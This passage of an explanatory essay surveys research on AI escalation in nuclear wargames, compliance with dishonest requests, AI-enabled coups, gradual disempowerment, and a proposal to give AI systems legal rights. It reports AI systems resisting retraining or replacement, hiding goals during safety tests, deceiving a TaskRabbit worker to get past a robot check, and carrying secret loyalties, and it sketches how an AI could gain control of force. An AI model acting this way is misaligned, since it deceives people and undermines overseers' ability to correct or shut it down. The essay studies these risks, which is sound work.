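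Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, observe that such experiments have produced headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. The rules of Payne's game explain some of the models' aggression. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a side that gained enough of it won. Making a concession therefore meant losing territory with no guarantee of anything in return, a commitment problem built into the game's design. The briefings also described one leader as anxious not to look weak and the other as fond of taking risks, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Payne answers that the three models behaved very differently under the same briefings. That is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but the briefings could still have made all three more aggressive.

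The sample is also small. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, it would have lost all four open-ended games about 3% of the time. The reversal is probably real, but Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. He also didn't test weaker versions of the models or human players, so his results can't show whether capability makes a model more warlike, or whether people under the same rules would have been gentler.

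Later experiments suggest that the set-up strongly affects how AI models behave. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The researchers expected escalation after reading Payne's work. In their first version, the players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a country with nuclear weapons against one that had none. Launching guaranteed victory, and the other country could not retaliate. The table shows the share of 30 runs in which each of five models launched when the prompt was in English.

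| Model | When losing | When level | When already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The three Claude models come from one developer and are listed in the table from smallest to largest, but their launch rates do not rise or fall steadily with size. Haiku, the smallest, had the lowest launch rate when losing, and Opus, the largest, had the lowest when level or winning.

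Touchent also changed how a single model reasoned. When Claude Sonnet was already winning, telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. With the same English prompt but the analysis done in Japanese, the rate was 37%. In Japanese, the model often brought up moral duty or the loss of life, which the prompt had never mentioned. The model's ability hardly changed between languages, so reasoning restrained it only when such considerations came up.

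These launch rates overstate how readily the models would recommend a real attack. The prompt described an academic game, and aggression in a game does not necessarily reflect a willingness to commit real violence. The prompt also told the models that their leadership expected them to win. Several models refuse to answer when someone asks directly about a nuclear strike.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study with more realistic choices, tested eight models, again including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used 151 expert-written scenarios, about half of them on how far to escalate a crisis. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22%. GPT-5.2, which launched in every one of Touchent's English runs, almost never did so here. Whether a model attacks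 evidently depends more on what the scenario rewards than on any fixed readiness to attack.

Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. When Jensen and colleagues asked models each question about escalation five times, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases. One crisis game is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would act in another.

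Few studies compare AI models with people. Jensen and colleagues had no human comparison group, but they describe a 2024 wargame about the United States and China in which Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. The wargame had no nuclear options and used models that are now several generations old.

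### Dishonesty on request

A model may also do wrong because somebody tells it to. Affonso cites research by Nils Köbis and colleagues in which language models complied with 79 to 98% of requests to act dishonestly, while people complied with 42%. Attempts to correct this worked less well on newer models than on older ones.

This counts against the idea that models grow more scrupulous as they improve, though the newer ones were presumably also trained differently. Complying with a request doesn't show that a model is inclined to harm or dominate anyone. But an obedient model will act dishonestly if told to, even if it cooperates well without such instructions.

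### Capability or training?

The most direct evidence that training matters comes from an experiment that changed a model's training but left its general ability about the same. Liu and colleagues retrained Mistral-7B, a small model whose cooperation had fallen with longer memory in all four games. They used examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all taken from a public goods game. With 80 rounds of memory, the retrained model's cooperation rate was 15 to 79 percentage points higher than the original's, depending on the game, even though three of the four games were not used in the retraining. The model did not lose general ability on tests of mathematics, factual knowledge and programming.

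About 98% of the training examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate more than to look ahead. Either way, a modest amount of training changed its behavior a great deal without raising its general ability. Nobody has shown that raising general ability while holding training fixed has a comparable effect.

On present evidence, training therefore predicts conduct better than capability does, at least among models facing the same situation. This conclusion is tentative, because the companies that build the most capable models may also work hardest on how those models behave, which would make the two influences hard to separate. Capability does seem to help a model see which actions serve its goal. It led the newer models to cooperate whenever that was plainly in their own interest, as in the harmony game. But in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma,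 where self-interest favoured defection, Claude cooperated and GPT-5.2 defected, although they understood the game equally well.

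## Who would hold power if machines did the fighting and the work

Some weapons now choose their own targets. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack two years earlier near the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, where a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers. People selected the area, and AI identified the targets within it. The soldiers were probably the first people killed this way. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", said the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy.

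Few rules restrict such weapons. Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) reports that armies have used drones widely in the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and that no proper legal framework covers lethal autonomous weapons. Thirteen years of talks at the United Nations have produced no binding limits, according to Overton's *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (2026). Le Poidevin's *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the two countries looked set to oppose even starting negotiations on such limits.

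If machines take over more of the fighting, they might obey the people who command them, which would strengthen whoever gives the orders. They might instead pursue goals of their own, and then perhaps nobody would control them.

### Soldiers who never refuse

Rulers have always needed soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials, who sometimes resign. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need. They mean systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons and planning strategy, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They think such systems could let a few people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy. The new ruler could then also replace his own supporters with machines.

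Suppose a president needs five brigades to shut down parliament, and each commander independently has an even chance of refusing. The chance that all five obey is about 3%. It rises to 25% if obedient machines run three of the brigades, and to 100% if they run all five. He may not need the whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

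| Risk factor | How it could lead to a coup | Main safeguards proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | A head of state orders robot troops to seize the capital | Train machines to put the law above any leader, and divide command of them |
| Secret loyalty | A company's chief executive hides a loyalty to himself in military systems | Audit models independently, buy from several suppliers and restrict who can alter a model |
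| Exclusive access to the best AI | A few officials hack into the army's robots, or secretly build their own | Share capabilities with auditors and legislators, and disclose what the systems can do |

Open loyalty could arise without a plot. In a crisis, an army might rush out robots trained to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief, without deciding which comes first. Secret loyalty would take more planning. A chief executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass that loyalty on to the next. Researchers have trained models with hidden aims, but in 2025 these were still easy to detect.

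Exclusive access is the most worrying of the three because it doesn't require the army to have adopted robots. Someone with automated factories and far better AI than everyone else could build thousands of small drones before anybody noticed. He could also use his AI to hide secret loyalties too well for auditors to find.

Forethought also suggests a simple off switch that doesn't depend on the machine's judgment, and possibly a ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. A determined leader could remove many of these protections. The reply is that many people who would seize power given an easy opportunity would not work for years to create one, and that leaders have reason to agree on limits now, while they don't know which of them will get the opportunity.

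### Laws, rivals and cautious generals

Machines that reliably obeyed the law might make coups harder, since human soldiers have followed many illegal orders. But machines running the same model would probably all fail together. Suppose one model runs all five brigades, and there is a 10% chance that its training has failed to make it refuse an illegal order. The chance that all five obey would then be 10%, three times the figure for the human commanders, even though each machine is much more likely to refuse than each human was. If five independently built models ran the brigades, the chance would be one in 100,000. Independence therefore matters more here than the quality of any one model. Using several suppliers would add little independence if they all used the same company's AI to design their weapons.

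The law may also be unclear. In a constitutional crisis, two people may both claim to be president, and a machine would have to pick one. Sometimes disobedience is better than following the rules. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a computer warning of incoming American missiles and reported it as a false alarm, although he couldn't be sure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI controlling dangerous weapons could leave room for that kind of disobedience.

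A plotter would also have to contend with other generals, companies and governments that had AI. Someone who controlled a tenth of the robots would have to worry about the rest. This obstacle is strong as long as nobody is far ahead, but it weakens if a single company or government project pulls away from the others. That is why Forethought warns against merging AI development into one national project without a strong reason. But rivalry between countries also pushes each of them to automate its army sooner.

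Armies may be slow to hand over control. The Bakhmut attack was a one-off test with ten drones, and people had to prepare and launch them, which a crew can still refuse to do. But a general who expects the enemy to use faster and cheaper machines may think it irresponsible not to do the same. Caution would give governments time to add safeguards, but each step of automation would still reduce the number of people who have to agree before a weapon fires.

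### When nobody needs the workers

People could lose power without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. People influence them deliberately by voting and by choosing what to buy. But a government also wants healthy, educated citizens because it taxes their work and recruits them into its army, and companies want customers who earn wages. About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

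If machines did the work more cheaply, companies that kept their human staff would lose to companies that replaced them, and countries would face similar pressure. Most tax would then come from the profits of AI. Kulveit and colleagues compare such countries to states that live on oil money and can ignore their citizens. A general strike today would stop nearly everything, including most machines. If machines could run without people, a government might hardly notice a strike. It could also watch for protests and break them up early, using machine police that, unlike human officers, would have no relatives among the protesters.

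Each loss of human influence could make the next more likely, even if nobody planned it and no machine sought power. For example, companies that profit from replacing people could spend the money on lobbying against laws that protect human jobs. People might stay comfortable while their influence shrank, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that machines could use more profitably.

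Some people who lack economic leverage still have power today. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway has enormous oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. These examples show that good institutions can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them. Citizens could also own shares in the machines. But a vote counts only if a government that loses an election leaves office, and shares are worth something only if a court can make a company pay its owners. People still staff the police and the courts in Norway, and nobody has seen what happens when machines do both the work and the enforcement.

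*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. Unemployment or unrest might lead governments to slow it. That seems quite possible while workers can still strike and soldiers can still side with them, so the timing of a backlash matters a great deal.

### Gaining force without weapons

Machines that act for themselves begin in a weaker position than any general, because they own nothing and people can switch them off. They would first have to gain control of force by persuasion, trade, theft or invention.

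*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes an early test in which GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit would help it get past a website check meant to keep out robots. Deceiving one worker is far from commanding troops, but in one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and it tells them all at once that a coup has already succeeded. Each officer might then give in because he believes the others have.

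Trade has produced armies before. The English East India Company started in 1600 as a group of merchants, and two centuries later it had an army of around 200,000 men, mostly Indians, paid largely from Indian taxes. But the company had armed ships and a royal charter from the beginning, and an AI system would start with neither. It might get weapons faster by stealing them, if armies connect large numbers of weapons to computers that a clever intruder could break into. Inventing a better weapon would help an AI system only if it could also get the weapon made.

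All these routes involve people at first, as dupes, employees or careless guards, and each gives people a chance to notice. The easiest route may be for people to hand over the weapons themselves, as the sultans of Egypt did when they armed the mamluks.

### When powerful AI would disempower people

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, assumes that AI systems gain a lot of power and asks whether people would then lose theirs. They wouldn't necessarily, because one party can gain power without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes richer, and her patients can also do more with their lives.

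The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes between domination, in which machines have illegitimate power over people, incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent lives, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity no longer shapes the course of civilisation. People could suffer one without the others. If machines spread through the galaxy and left people a pleasant Earth, humanity would be disenfranchised but comfortable.

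A machine might want to control people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. It would have to be strong enough to control them but weak enough to need or fear them, a range that Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". Even then, force might be a bad choice, because people would retaliate with whatever AI they still controlled, and other AI systems might take their side. Hiring people could be cheaper and safer than forcing them to work.

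A machine far above this range would have little reason to order people around, but it might take the resources they live on. Bales thinks this depends largely on how far its goals extend. A program that gives advice on one share purchase within the next minute needs very few resources. A program told to make as much money as possible, with no limit or end date, could always use more land and energy. He considers the evidence for the most extreme scenarios speculative and would be sceptical of them without better evidence.

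Practical limits on AI also give reason for optimism. AI needs chips, electricity and buildings, all of which people own and guard. Banks can freeze accounts, and a machine that bribed one official could still be stopped by another. These limits make a sudden takeover by systems like today's unlikely, but they are less reassuring in the long run because they depend on people continuing to run the power stations, banks and police.

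### A bargain between people and machines

Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Their aim is to protect people, and the argument does not depend on whether AI systems have feelings.

The argument begins with the present law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. A company whose model shares 40% of the company's goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The old model has reason to resist if it is capable enough and cares about its own goals. An "attack" by people includes shutting down or retraining the AI, and an attack by the AI includes anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. In each pair of payoffs, the first number is people's.

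| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000.

A law against deleting AI systems might lead people to exploit the AI less harshly, and the AI might then obey instead of attacking. For this to work, people must get more than 3,000, or they would prefer to leave the AI alone, and the AI must get more than 1,000, or it would rebel. If exploitation produces 5,000, people can take 3,500 and leave the AI 1,500. If it produces only 3,999, no division satisfies both. The AI would also suspect that people might repeal the law once it became inconvenient.

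Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. For example, an AI system could design a vaccine in return for computer time. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals bring each side 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would.

That calculation gives distant deals the same weight as immediate ones and assumes they will happen. If p is the chance after each deal that there will be another, the expected total is 3/(1 − p), which exceeds 5,000 only if p is above 99.94%. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting later deals would generally just mean more were needed, but below that threshold no number of deals is enough. The numbers are illustrative, and AI systems might make thousands of deals a day, so the condition may be easier to meet than it looks. Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium. As in the stag hunt, each side has to trust the other, and a law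 that grants AI systems rights might help by showing that people intend to cooperate.

### What happens as the machines get stronger

The two sides are equals in the payoff table. Salib and Goldstein give another example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40% from fighting. If AI's chance of winning rose to 95%, it would expect 76%. Peace would still be possible because war would still destroy 20%, but people could keep at most 24%. Trade could therefore prevent a war while people's share kept shrinking, as one would expect if force comes first.

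People who saw this coming might strike early, for the same reason that a declining state attacks a rising one. Suppose people and AI systems have 100 units to divide this year and 100 next year, and a fight costs each side 10. People have a 90% chance of winning now but only 5% next year. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 to them. If they wait, they can get at most 100 this year and 15 next year, for a total of 115.

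Salib and Goldstein think gains from trade can overcome this problem. In the example, trade can do this only if it makes next year's output at least twelve times as large, because people could keep only a twentieth of that output plus the 10 units the AI saves by not fighting.

Trade also has to remain worthwhile for the machines. Salib and Goldstein compare them to a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays a slower accountant $300 to do it, because the half hour is worth $500 to her. Similarly, an AI system short of chips might pay people to maintain its computers. But Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would gain by cutting off people's supply. Even an AI with work to offer might not pay enough for people to live on. Horses could still pull ploughs after farmers bought tractors, but their work was no longer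 worth the cost of their feed.

To preserve the balance of power, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to improve or copy themselves without oversight and invest in ways for people to shut down AI or destroy the chip supply in an emergency. These measures seem sensible, but somebody has to enforce them. Contracts also rely on courts, which rely on police. If machines did the policing, the safety of people's property would depend on how obedient those machines were. The proposal could make peace more attractive while neither side can easily win, but it doesn't create that balance.

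### Is control over machines coercion?

For now, owners control their AI systems. Salib and Goldstein note that the law lets owners copy, change, restrict or delete a system, and that the state would help them if the system resisted. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it was retiring GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT.

Suppose a model has a goal and obeys its owner only because it expects the owner to delete or retrain it if it refuses. The threat makes refusal worse for that goal, so this looks like coercion in the narrow sense. Like a serf, the model also has nowhere to go, since somebody owns every computer it could run on and the authorities would return it if it escaped.

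One can also argue that threats have little to do with why AI models obey. Developers mostly get obedience by training a model to do what they ask, and a model that has no wish to refuse doesn't need to be threatened. If it has no interests, it can't be threatened at all, because nothing can make it worse off. But training may not be gentler than coercion. Many people would be more disturbed by a lord who could make his serfs want to stay than by one who kept them there with guards.

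The test of whether a labourer was coerced is what he would have done if the guards had left. Similarly, a model that behaves the same way when it believes nobody can shut it down or retrain it is not obeying a threat. Most ordinary use of AI probably passes this test. But Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models hid their goals during safety tests or resisted attempts to change them. Where fear of retraining, or something that works like fear, shapes what a model does, "coercion" fits better.

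Control over AI systems wouldn't be wrong just because it was coercive. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that people could give AI systems rights and still switch off a dangerous one, provided the law set out a fair procedure for doing so.
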